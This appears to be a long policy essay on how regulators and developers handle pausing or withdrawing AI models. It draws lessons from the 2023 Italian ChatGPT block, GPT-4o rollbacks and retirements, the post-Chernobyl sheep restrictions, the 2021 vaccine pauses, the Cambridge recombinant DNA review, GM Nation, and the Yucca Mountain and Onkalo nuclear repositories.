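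On 11 April the Garante published its conditions. By the end of the month OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until 30 September to introduce a proper age verification system. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. Because the authority set a later deadline for age verification, millions of people did not have to wait for that system before using ChatGPT again.

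The block's effect on work is less clear than it first appeared. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first studied more than 8,000 programmers and found that output in Italy fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block also rose. A later version of the study, with over 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced programmers did slightly more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. Officials estimating a recall's effects in advance should expect to overestimate some and underestimate others.

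### Notice, substitutes, partial withdrawal and appeal

| Case | Notice to users | Substitute | Who kept or regained access early | Way to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None | Other chatbots | Nobody in Italy | Court |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None | The previous version | Nobody | Complaint to OpenAI |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | Paying users, within days | Public protest |
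| GPT-4o retirement, 2026 | 15 days | Newer models | Business customers and programmers | Public protest |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | None | Opus 4.8 and rival models | Selected American organisations (Mythos 5) | Court, or private talks |

Advance notice can be dangerous when a model helps attackers, because they would use the model as much as possible before the deadline. Notice has little downside when a developer retires a model for commercial reasons. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends a published schedule and a period in which the old and new models run side by side, which would also let people test whether the new model can do their work.

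The April 2025 rollback went smoothly largely because OpenAI had an earlier version ready that people already knew. Developers could be required to keep such a version available while a new model is on probation. The earlier version won't help if it has the same fault, or if people relied on something that only the new one could do.

Partial withdrawal spares the users who pose little risk, but only if the developer can identify them in time. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners on 12 June, and it took two weeks to agree on a list of organisations for Mythos 5. Hospitals, utilities and other essential users, including those in allied countries, could register before any emergency. Registering would mean giving a company or government more information about who uses the models, and some users will reasonably refuse.

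None of the five cases offered users a quick appeal to an independent reviewer. Legion LegalTech had to challenge the whole order in federal court, although its immediate problem was access for its staff in Canada. A reviewer with the power to grant exemptions within two or three days could have handled that request separately. The reviewer would also need the power to refuse, since a customer may know nothing about the risk its access creates for others.

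## When experts imposed caution and those affected rejected it

In 1986 British officials stopped hill farmers from selling their sheep after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and in 2021 health authorities suspended two Covid-19 vaccines. Both measures resembled an AI recall because officials, trying to prevent a harm that few people could see, took away something people depended on. The farmers came to distrust much of what the officials told them. Many Europeans accepted the vaccine pause but not the all-clear that followed.

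### The sheep ban

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the Chernobyl cloud and onto parts of upland Britain. Scientists and politicians called the effects negligible. But on 20 June, the government banned farmers in several areas, including Cumbria in north-west England, from moving or slaughtering sheep. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. The farmers could cope with that, because few of their lambs would be ready to sell before late August. After three weeks, however, the government extended the ban indefinitely in a smaller area.

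In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne drew on long interviews with Cumbrian hill farmers and traced the failed forecast to an assumption about soil. In the alkaline clay that scientists had studied, caesium binds to the soil and plants can't take it up. They therefore expected lambs to eat contaminated grass only once, after which their caesium levels would fall. But upland soil is acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots kept taking it up and the lambs kept eating it. Scientists took about two years to find the mistake, although some ecologists told Wynne's team afterwards that they had known and had warned the government.

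The forecast that caesium levels would soon drop did most harm to the farmers who believed it. Farmers could sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but marked lambs fetched very little. Lowland farmers bought them cheaply, waited for the caesium to clear, and often made a good profit. Scientists advised the hill farmers to keep their lambs until levels dropped. Those who did ran short of grass, and then lost their compensation because they hadn't sold in time.

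Officials also ignored what the farmers knew about grazing. They suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but hill farms have little of it, and one farmer said the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days". In one experiment, scientists spread a mineral called bentonite on the ground to bind the caesium, and fenced sheep into the treated plots. Farmers warned that the sheep were used to roaming the open fells and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

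### Suspicion of Sellafield

Many farmers doubted that the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The land that stayed contaminated formed a crescent close to Sellafield, a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. The authorities had kept much about that fire secret. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they disbelieved the scientists in 1986, many answered by talking about the 1957 fire.

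Some farmers blamed Sellafield for all of the contamination, while scientists ruled it out as a source. The scientists said they could tell Sellafield's caesium from Chernobyl's by the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. They later accepted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire at Sellafield, so both groups had been wrong.

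The Ministry of Agriculture made the suspicion worse. When farmers asked for measurements taken on the high fells before the accident, the ministry first sent data from after the accident, then pre-accident data from the lowland coast. The farmers concluded that it was hiding the measurements or had never taken them. A representative of their union told Wynne that perhaps there was hope for the future when a scientist "says he doesn't know".

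Few of them voiced these views in public, partly because relatives and neighbours worked at Sellafield. Wynne thought an ordinary attitude survey might have recorded them as "don't knows".

### Twenty-six years

According to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*, inspectors later held a radiation monitor against each sheep a farmer wanted to move. Sheep that failed got a dye mark and stayed under restriction for three months. The aim was to keep meat with more than 1,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram out of the food chain.

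Wynne gives more than 4,000 restricted farms, while the Welsh health minister, Lesley Griffiths (2012), gave 9,800 holdings with over 4 million sheep. Northern Ireland lifted its controls in 2000 and Scotland in 2010. The BBC's *Post-Chernobyl disaster sheep controls lifted on last UK farms* reports that controls ended on the last eight farms in Cumbria and 327 in Wales in 2012. Restrictions forecast to last three weeks had lasted almost 26 years on those farms.

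By then some farmers may have had a financial reason to keep the controls. The UK government (2012) estimated that removing them would cost businesses £340,000 a year and save them £80,000, presumably because farmers would lose the payments they received for having their sheep monitored.

### Disputes over Wynne's reading

Wynne argued that the scientists had threatened the farmers' identity as skilled specialists, and that people's trust in experts depends on their relationship with those experts. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, questions whether the episode needs this explanation. A simpler explanation is that the scientists made a confident forecast, it failed, and they didn't admit it. I think this accounts for most of the anger, but explaining why so many farmers suspected Sellafield in particular also requires the history.

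Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew a different lesson in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), where they wanted to separate expertise from political rights. They argued that the farmers deserved a hearing about grazing because they were uncertified experts in it, and that the case does not support letting the general public decide technical questions. Wynne (2008) replied that such critics had misread him, because these disputes are also about people's concerns and what an issue means to them. The two positions are compatible, since a London shopper who could not have improved the bentonite trial still had as good a claim as any scientist to say how much caesium she would accept in her lamb.

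Wynne quotes farmers at length without saying how many shared each view, and he interviewed them after the forecast had failed, when it was easy to remember having doubted it. A comparison with Welsh farmers, who lived under the same restrictions but much further from Sellafield, would have helped show how much the plant's history mattered. Listening to the farmers would have saved the scientists from a bad experiment and some bad advice, but admirers of the case tend to overlook that nothing in Wynne's account suggests the farmers knew how caesium behaves in peat.

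### Two vaccines suspended

By 10 March 2021, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had received reports of blood clots in 30 of the about 5 million people given the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the vaccine the next day, and by 16 March, 17 EU countries had done so. The EMA said clots were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population, and the World Health Organization recommended continuing to use the vaccine. Governments that paused argued that the cases were few but serious enough to investigate before resuming.

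On 18 March the EMA concluded that the benefits of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed using it within days, though Denmark and Norway did not. Sciencenews.dk's *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness despite Oxford-AstraZeneca pause* reports that on 7 April the agency announced that the vaccine probably did cause a rare kind of clot, combined with a low platelet count. Each side had therefore been partly right, since the overall number of clots was normal but a few were of this rare kind. Many countries then limited the vaccine to older people, who were at greater risk from Covid-19.

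The American pause followed fewer cases. Six of the nearly 7 million people given the Johnson & Johnson vaccine had developed a rare clot, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Researchers find more favorable attitudes toward vaccination after J&J vaccine hold* (2021). This was less than one case per million, though the risk was higher for women under 50, who made up most of the cases. Federal agencies recommended the pause on 13 April "out of an abundance of caution" and lifted it on 23 April after reviewing the data.

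### What happened to confidence in Europe

Europeans lost a lot of trust in the AstraZeneca vaccine. Britain, which never paused its use, was the exception, with 77 percent still calling it safe in a poll described in YouGov's *Europeans now see AstraZeneca vaccine as unsafe, following blood clots scare* (2021). Confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines did not fall.

Willingness to take any vaccine is harder to judge. In an online survey by Eurofound, an EU agency, the share of respondents who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose from 25 percent before the suspensions to 34 percent afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Vaccine Hesitancy Rose in EU After Pause in AstraZeneca Shots*. But hesitancy was already rising before the suspensions, and Eurofound recruited people partly through Facebook, so different kinds of people may have answered in different weeks.

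Researchers can remove some of these problems by comparing countries that paused with countries that didn't. If hesitancy rises by 10 points in the first group and by 3 in the second, they attribute the extra 7 points to the pause. Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022), in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, did this with 35,390 of Eurofound's respondents and found that suspension raised hesitancy by 6.8 points. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, used the same survey without comparison countries. They found that hesitancy rose by 4 points in the week after the suspensions, but most of the increase faded. The increase came from people with low trust in science, while those with high trust hardly reacted. Because both teams used the same survey, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different ones.

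In *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, Jain and Lorgelly (2022) compared vaccination rates up to early May in 19 countries that paused the vaccine and 9 that did not. The pause was associated with a fall of 0.52 percentage points in the share of adults with a first dose, which could easily be chance. But the result implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

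People in the comparison countries also heard about the suspensions. *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) tracked eight Western countries daily and found that acceptance fell in several of them, partly in response to suspensions elsewhere. If a pause in France also makes people nervous in a country that did not pause, comparing the two countries will underestimate the effect of the pause.

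I would give Jain and Lorgelly the most weight on actual vaccination, because they had both a comparison group and records of doses given. Agosti and colleagues have better evidence on the immediate reaction. Both results can be true, since many people who said in a survey in late March that they were unlikely to get vaccinated could have changed their minds by May.

### What happened in the United States

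The American pause applied to the whole country at once, so researchers had no unaffected states to compare. A team from four universities surveyed more than 18,750 people that April and found no harm to attitudes toward vaccination, according to Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021). The team also questioned some of the same people again after the pause, so any change in their answers must come from people changing their minds rather than from a difference between samples. Immediately after the pause, a slightly larger share of unvaccinated people favoured vaccination.

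Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, tracked 56,193 unvaccinated Americans. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. This slowdown may not mean that the pause reassured people, because people left the group when they got vaccinated. Suppose 40 of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant. If 20 of the willing ones get vaccinated, 40 of the remaining 80 are hesitant, so the share rises from 40 to 50 percent without anyone changing their mind. The rise slows when fewer willing people leave the group.

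The most alarming estimate of the Johnson & Johnson pause's effects comes from a Stanford honours thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022). Kohler calculated that the pause left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June and may have led to as many as 500 extra deaths from Covid-19, far more than the clots it probably prevented. He used real vaccination data, but his result depends on a model of how fast vaccination would have continued without the pause. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* attributes the slowdown to the fact that most of the keen people had already been vaccinated. Kohler's estimate is a reason for regulators to take the harm from a pause seriously, but it is weak evidence of how large that harm was.

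### Does a pause destroy trust or protect it?

When the United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, the White House argued that the pause should make people more confident that vaccines were safe, while state officials feared it would strengthen doubts, according to KFF Health News' *How the J&J pause affects the total vaccination effort*. Neither prediction was very accurate. PolitiFact's *Did Johnson & Johnson pause harm vaccine confidence* collected polls in which willingness to get vaccinated mostly held up, while trust in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was low and falling. People seem to have blamed that vaccine more than vaccination in general.

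Losing trust in a product can be reasonable. A 30-year-old who became wary of the AstraZeneca vaccine in March had more reason to be by April, when regulators confirmed a probable link to rare blood clots. A government that kept using the vaccine and was slow to admit the link might have lost more trust than one that paused, but no study of these pauses can show whether it would have. Experiments on candour about vaccines are consistent with this possibility, since openness about drawbacks lowered acceptance of the vaccine but raised trust in the authorities.

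The harm from waiting also depended on which other vaccines were available. In Italy, people could switch to Pfizer. South Africa also paused Johnson & Johnson, and the blog Absolutely Maybe points out that the pause did serious harm there because the country had few other vaccines to offer.

### Where the two cases differ

| | Sheep restrictions | Vaccine suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Could people check the experts' assumption? | Partly. Farmers could see fenced sheep lose condition and lambs fail repeated tests. | No. Only pooled medical records could reveal a risk of about one in a million. |
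| Who paid? | Farmers, with partial compensation | People who waited for a dose. Many could take another vaccine. |
| How long did it last? | 26 years on the last farms, after a forecast of three weeks | About a week in most of Europe and ten days in the United States |
| Did the experts admit error? | Not at the time, according to Wynne | The EMA publicly revised its view of the clots within three weeks. |

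In both cases officials relied too heavily on an average. Scientists treated upland farms as if they had ordinary clay soil, and early figures on clots covered everyone who had been vaccinated, although the risk fell mainly on younger people. The vaccine regulators recovered faster, partly because they had promised only to investigate, so the EMA could change its position without breaking a promise. The scientists in Cumbria could not do the same after telling farmers to expect three weeks of restrictions.

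### What carries over to AI

Users of an AI model can check a plan for doing without it, much as the farmers could have checked the advice about valley grass. Suppose a regulator tells hospitals to go back to an older model for six weeks. A hospital technician may know that the night shift's software won't run on it, and asking her beforehand takes little effort. If the regulator also offers compensation, it should not deny it to hospitals that waited because officials told them the pause would be short.

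She can't check the danger in the same way. A hospital that has used a model for a year without trouble has learned almost nothing about whether the model could help a stranger attack a power grid. Hill farmers could watch their own lambs fail a radiation check. With AI, the evidence may belong to the developer, and the harm may fall on people who have never used the model. The developer's past conduct will then influence what people believe, as the 1957 fire did in Cumbria.

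Vaccine regulators could also count cases of clotting as they appeared one at a time. They knew roughly how many doses people had received, so six cases gave a warning before there were hundreds. An AI regulator might have no cases to count before the first disaster, because attackers hide what they do and every copy of a model has the same fault. The regulator may therefore have to order a pause without any known casualties, and people who lose access to the model will have more reason to doubt the decision than vaccine recipients had.

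The effects of an AI pause will be harder to measure. Europe's governments acted separately, which annoyed the EMA's supporters but let researchers compare countries. When a developer switches off a model worldwide, no customers keep access, so researchers have no comparison group. If it is safe enough, the developer could restore access in stages to randomly chosen groups of customers, and researchers could compare those who got the model back early with those who waited.

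The fear that a pause will destroy public confidence is a weaker objection for AI than it was for vaccines. Governments needed most adults to get vaccinated, so a few percentage points of extra hesitancy could lead to deaths, but no government needs most adults to use a particular chatbot. Lost confidence would matter more for a medical model that patients must trust before they follow its advice, but those patients are easy to identify and consult.

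## When experts accepted a risk and publics refused it

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped Harvard and MIT from doing some genetic experiments, two weeks after the US government issued safety rules for them. Much of the British public rejected genetically modified (GM) crops in 2003, and Nevada has fought a nuclear waste repository ever since Congress chose the site in 1987. In each case the public was more cautious than most of the responsible experts. Cambridge allowed the experiments within a year, but Britain still grows no GM crops commercially and the Nevada site holds no waste. Finland, which also had nuclear waste to dispose of, has licensed a repository in a town that could have refused it.

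### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues in July 1974 to postpone two kinds of experiment with it. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Nobody could enforce the request, but scientists everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

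In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They had little data, but they decided that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines, which ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4.

The scientists reached agreement within days partly because their agenda was narrow. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, explain that the organisers deliberately left out ethics because they were short of time and thought genetic engineering of people was too remote to discuss. The meeting also did little about weapons. Matthew Meselson, an expert on both bacterial genetics and biological warfare, did not attend, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.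 The participants agreed on how to contain an accident without asking the people who lived near the laboratories whether they would accept the remaining risk.

### Cambridge stops the work

When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, it announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned viruses and plasmids but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts how some of Harvard's own biologists objected, a weekly newspaper put the dispute on its cover, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings. When Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's school of public health how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, the dean said he would sympathise with the mayor.

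On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to experiments that required P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and the council later extended the halt by another three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

In the City of Cambridge (1976) letter announcing the board, Sullivan rejected two obvious designs. If he mixed supporters and opponents with neutral citizens, the first two groups would spend their time trying to win over the third. A panel of scientists seemed no better, because scientists had started the dispute and few of them were likely to be undecided. He chose residents instead, including:

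- the city's health commissioner
- a doctor specialising in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse
- a structural engineer
- a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital
- a businessman who had been mayor

Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* reports that the panel had nine members, while the local newspaper Cambridge Day reports seven, none of whom had done biological research. Sullivan picked the members himself, unlike the organisers of a citizens' assembly. A manager who wanted a particular answer could have used the same power to get it.

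The board worked like a jury. Sullivan had given it two months, but it met twice a week for about four. Members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", a demanding standard that can still be met because it allows some risk.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules required safety training for workers and the inclusion of laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees. Technicians would probably be the first to catch anything that escaped, so these conditions dealt with who bore the risk as well as how large it was.

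Vellucci proposed a complete ban in February. When it failed, he joined the other eight councillors in approving the board's recommendations, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that Meselson and the biologist George Wald, who disagreed about the research, both praised the board's work.

In its report, which Scheffler quotes, the board proudly wrote that the universities' possible loss of money and researchers was never an issue in its deliberations. This kept the most powerful interest in the city from deciding the matter. But if a board reviewing an AI model ignored all the harms of delay, it would also ignore patients waiting for a treatment. Patients were waiting in 1977 too, though nobody could yet be sure that the research would help them. The following year, scientists used recombinant bacteria to make human insulin.

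### The research and the industry since 1977

Berg and Singer report that by 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, and regulators had stopped supervising most of them. Cambridge Day found no known public health crisis by June 2026. The good record continued after regulators relaxed the strict rules, so the rules can't explain all of it, and the worst fears of accidents were almost certainly wrong. The record is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, which the Harvard geneticist George Church thinks the debate ignored.

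The council extended its rules to private companies in 1981 and made them share the cost of enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. A year later, a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president had to take samples from the sewers and answer officials' questions, but Biogen stayed in Cambridge, where about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits.

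MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains why strict rules may have helped the industry. A bank financing a laboratory building wants assurance that the city will still allow the work in ten years, and a settled ordinance provided some. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, also argue that the ordinance anchored the industry in Cambridge. But Harvard and MIT gave companies another strong reason to come, and California built a large biotechnology industry too. The case shows that an industry can grow rapidly under strict local rules, which counters the claim that any restriction drives an industry away, but it doesn't show that the rules caused the growth.

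The Cambridge Public Health Department thinks the rules also reassured residents. Its *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) reports that recent disputes over new laboratories in Cambridge were about nuisance and housing, while fear drove the debates in outlying towns. The department runs the system it is praising, but residents who complain mainly about nuisance and housing have probably stopped worrying about an epidemic.

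### GM Nation

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. It commissioned a scientific review, a Cabinet Office study of costs and benefits, and a public debate called GM Nation. According to the New Statesman (2003), the debate had a budget of £500,000, less than a penny per person, and a steering group of supporters, opponents and agnostics.

McCarthy (2003) reported in *GM crops?* that people held 675 public meetings about GM crops over six weeks and sent in about 37,000 feedback forms. Greenpeace's *The politics of GM in the UK* says that 86 percent of participants opposed growing the crops. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, so the organisers also recruited ten small groups of people with little previous involvement in the issue. Each group met at the beginning and end of the debate, according to The Open University.

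Independent evaluators then commissioned a survey of 1,363 people who matched the population. Only 36 percent opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). This isn't directly comparable to the 86 percent of forms that opposed growing GM crops, because the survey figure is about food. But if 36 percent of the public also opposed the crops, opponents must have been about 11 times as likely as everyone else to send in a form.

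McCarthy reports that an industry group claimed campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the forms, and that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected the claim. The forms could be unrepresentative even if nobody orchestrated them, because people rarely spend an evening on a subject they don't care about.

The survey still found unease about GM food. In Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85 percent thought too little was known about its long-term health effects, and 79 percent wanted regulators independent of the government. But 56 percent thought the crops could benefit developing countries. Most people seem to have wanted caution, and fewer wanted a permanent refusal.

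The organisers concluded that participants grew more sceptical of GM as they learned more, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). They based this partly on the recruited groups, so self-selection cannot fully explain it. But ten small groups are weak evidence about a whole country. Their members also lacked the government's main scientific report, the science review, which came out on 21 July, three days after the debate ended. The 1996 American committee that recommended combining analysis with deliberation wanted each to inform the other, which this timetable made impossible.

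Many participants also suspected that the government had already made up its mind. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reports that one called the debate "only a camouflage". According to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, the evaluators thought the government's statements and actions around that time could have undermined the debate's credibility.

### What happened to the crops

The science review found little risk to health from the GM foods then on sale, but it took the possible harm to farmland wildlife more seriously. Large farm trials, whose results followed in October 2003, compared conventional crops with GM crops that could survive powerful weedkillers. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds, and so less food for insects and birds. GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize, partly because farmers treated the conventional crop with atrazine, a harsh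 weedkiller that Europe was about to ban.

In March 2004 the government said it would oppose growing the beet and rape the way they had been grown in the trials, but it approved the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic. The public therefore got roughly what it wanted, though the government had not simply followed the debate. The trials had provided a good reason for caution, but it was different from the worry about food safety that many people had expressed.

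Supporters of GM crops argue that refusing them was costly. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and had reduced pesticide use by 37 percent. British farmers probably gave up much smaller gains, because the benefits were larger in developing countries, and larger for crops that resist insects than for the weedkiller-tolerant crops on offer in Britain. Britain may also have lost crops that its scientists might have developed if there had been a market for them, but nobody can count those.

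In England, the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 has since created an easier route to market for gene-edited plants whose changes could also have come from traditional breeding. The rules for plants took effect in November 2025. Plants with genes from unrelated species remain under the older, stricter GM rules. Most individuals who answered a government consultation in 2021 had wanted gene-edited organisms to stay under those rules too. Like the people who filled in the GM Nation forms, these respondents were self-selected, so the government may not have overridden the wider public when it went ahead.

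### Yucca Mountain and Onkalo

In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to consider only one site for the country's most radioactive waste, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The law let the state object, and the governor did so in 2002, but Congress overrode him by a majority vote. The Obama administration ended the project in 2010. OKDiario's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert* reports that the United States had spent nearly $15 billion, and that government auditors found the department had cited no technical or safety reason for stopping. Donald Trump's first administration tried and failed to revive the project between 2017 and 2019, according to American Journal News' *O'Donnell says storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain is a "complicated question"*.

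Finnish law lets a municipality veto a nuclear facility proposed within its borders, and neither the government nor parliament can override the veto. Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20–7 in January 2000 to accept the repository now called Onkalo, and parliament approved it the next year. The government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026, according to OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026).

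| | Yucca Mountain | Onkalo |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of site | 1987, by Congress | 2000–2001, by the government and parliament with Eurajoki's consent |
| Power to refuse | Nevada could object, but Congress could override it | Eurajoki had a veto |
| Planned capacity | About 70,000 tonnes | 6,500 tonnes |
| Cost | Nearly $15 billion spent | About €1 billion ($1.16 billion) for the project |
| Late 2026 | Still the designated site, with licensing suspended | Licensed, with final tests to complete |

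The difference in spending is smaller when measured per tonne of planned capacity, at about $214,000 for Yucca Mountain and $178,000 for Onkalo. But Finland got a repository that is almost ready to use for its money, while the United States got test tunnels and a licence application.

Finland was also slow. When it licensed construction in 2015, it expected the repository to open around 2023, according to SBS's *Finland approves underground nuclear waste storage plan*. The owner, Posiva, later changed the clay that surrounds the waste canisters, and the nuclear safety authority, STUK, needed evidence that the new clay would work for tens of thousands of years. The deadline for STUK's opinion had moved three times by December 2025, according to its *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*. STUK gave a positive opinion in August 2026, as the American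 Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026) reports.

Eurajoki accepted the repository 26 years before the regulator was satisfied that it could operate safely. Its consent did not replace the safety assessment. Posiva still cannot bury any fuel until the regulator approves the final tests, according to UA.News' *Finland grants licence to Onkalo nuclear fuel repository*. The physicist Edwin Lyman still sees uncertainties, including how copper canisters corrode over very long periods, but he calls deep burial "the least bad option", OKDiario reports.

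The United States has more than 95,000 metric tons of nuclear waste with no permanent storage site (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to volunteer to host sites (OKDiario). It received 28 applications from 26 states. In July it announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho for sites that could also bring reactors, factories and nearly 25,000 jobs (Pahrump Valley Times, *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’*). The department expects that Congress would have to change the law that makes Yucca Mountain the only permitted repository (Pahrump Valley Times, *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*).

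A state can offer a site without the consent of the people who live nearby. Homeland Security Newswire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* reports that West Virginia proposed a quarry near Harpers Ferry, but residents and local officials found out only after the state had submitted its application. They objected, and the governor withdrew the state from consideration.

### Does early participation lead to acceptance?

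The public does not always accept a technology when officials involve it early, although people often draw that conclusion from cases like these. West Virginia fits the conclusion, but Cambridge and GM Nation do not. Cambridge's residents accepted the research even though they had no say until scientists had agreed on the rules and Harvard had planned its laboratory. In Britain, the public remained opposed or uneasy after having a say before any commercial planting.

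The public's power to refuse fits these cases better than timing does. Cambridge could ban the experiments, and Eurajoki could block the repository. Participants in GM Nation could only advise ministers, and Congress overrode Nevada's objection. When people can refuse, the other side has to offer them something, and they have less reason to suspect that the hearing is a formality.

But a veto doesn't guarantee acceptance. In Cumbria, the English county where farmers had suspected the Sellafield nuclear plant after Chernobyl, the British government invited local councils to consider hosting a nuclear waste repository, with the right to withdraw. After several years of consultation, the county council ended the process in January 2013, although the council in Copeland, the borough that contains Sellafield, had voted to continue.

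Cumbria's split also shows how much the outcome depends on whose consent counts. Nye County, where Yucca Mountain is, has supported the repository while the state of Nevada has opposed it. If American law had given the veto to the county, the project might have gone ahead with local consent. An official who wants acceptance can therefore draw the boundary around the people who will get the jobs. This is a particular problem for AI because a dangerous model could harm people anywhere. The council of a town with a data centre could agree to host the computers, but it has no right to accept the risk of a cyberattack on behalf of a hospital in another country.

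Compensation may help explain Finland's success. Eurajoki expected tax revenue, and Posiva agreed to lease a manor house from the municipality and lend it money for a new old people's home. But offering money can also reduce support. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss area that was a candidate for a waste repository. They found that 51 percent were willing to accept it, but only 25 percent were when they were also offered yearly payments. Some people may have accepted the repository as a civic duty until the payment made them see it as a poor deal. Others may have taken the offer as a sign that the danger was greater than they had thought.

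Trust was probably important too. British ministers had assured people that beef was safe during the "mad cow" epidemic, then had to admit in 1996, seven years before GM Nation, that the disease had probably spread to humans. Finns generally trust their authorities more than the British or Americans do, and Eurajoki had lived with reactors for two decades, so other countries may learn little from its consent. But national culture can't explain everything, since the United States has run an underground repository for waste from nuclear weapons production near Carlsbad, New Mexico, since 1999, with strong support from the town.

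There are too few cases to separate the effects of power, money, trust and culture. They do show that participation can lead to lasting refusal as well as lasting acceptance, so an AI developer that consults people only to win their approval may not get it. A developer that isn't prepared to change its plans would do less damage by saying so at the start than by holding a debate like GM Nation.

### Were the publics wrong about the facts?

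Some public objections to recombinant DNA research and genetically modified (GM) food were poorly informed. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that a monster might crawl out of a laboratory, and a group of residents claimed that an accident could be worse than a nuclear explosion. In a 2002 European survey, little more than a third of respondents knew that ordinary tomatoes, like GM ones, contain genes. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no substantiated sign that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

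How people act on a mistaken fear affects whether they can learn that it was mistaken. Cambridge, Massachusetts, allowed recombinant DNA research under supervision, so its residents could see year after year that nothing terrible happened. Britain could watch other countries eat GM food, but it collected little evidence from its own farms after the trials. A complete ban on an AI model would also produce little evidence about its risk, while limited access for users who report problems would produce some.

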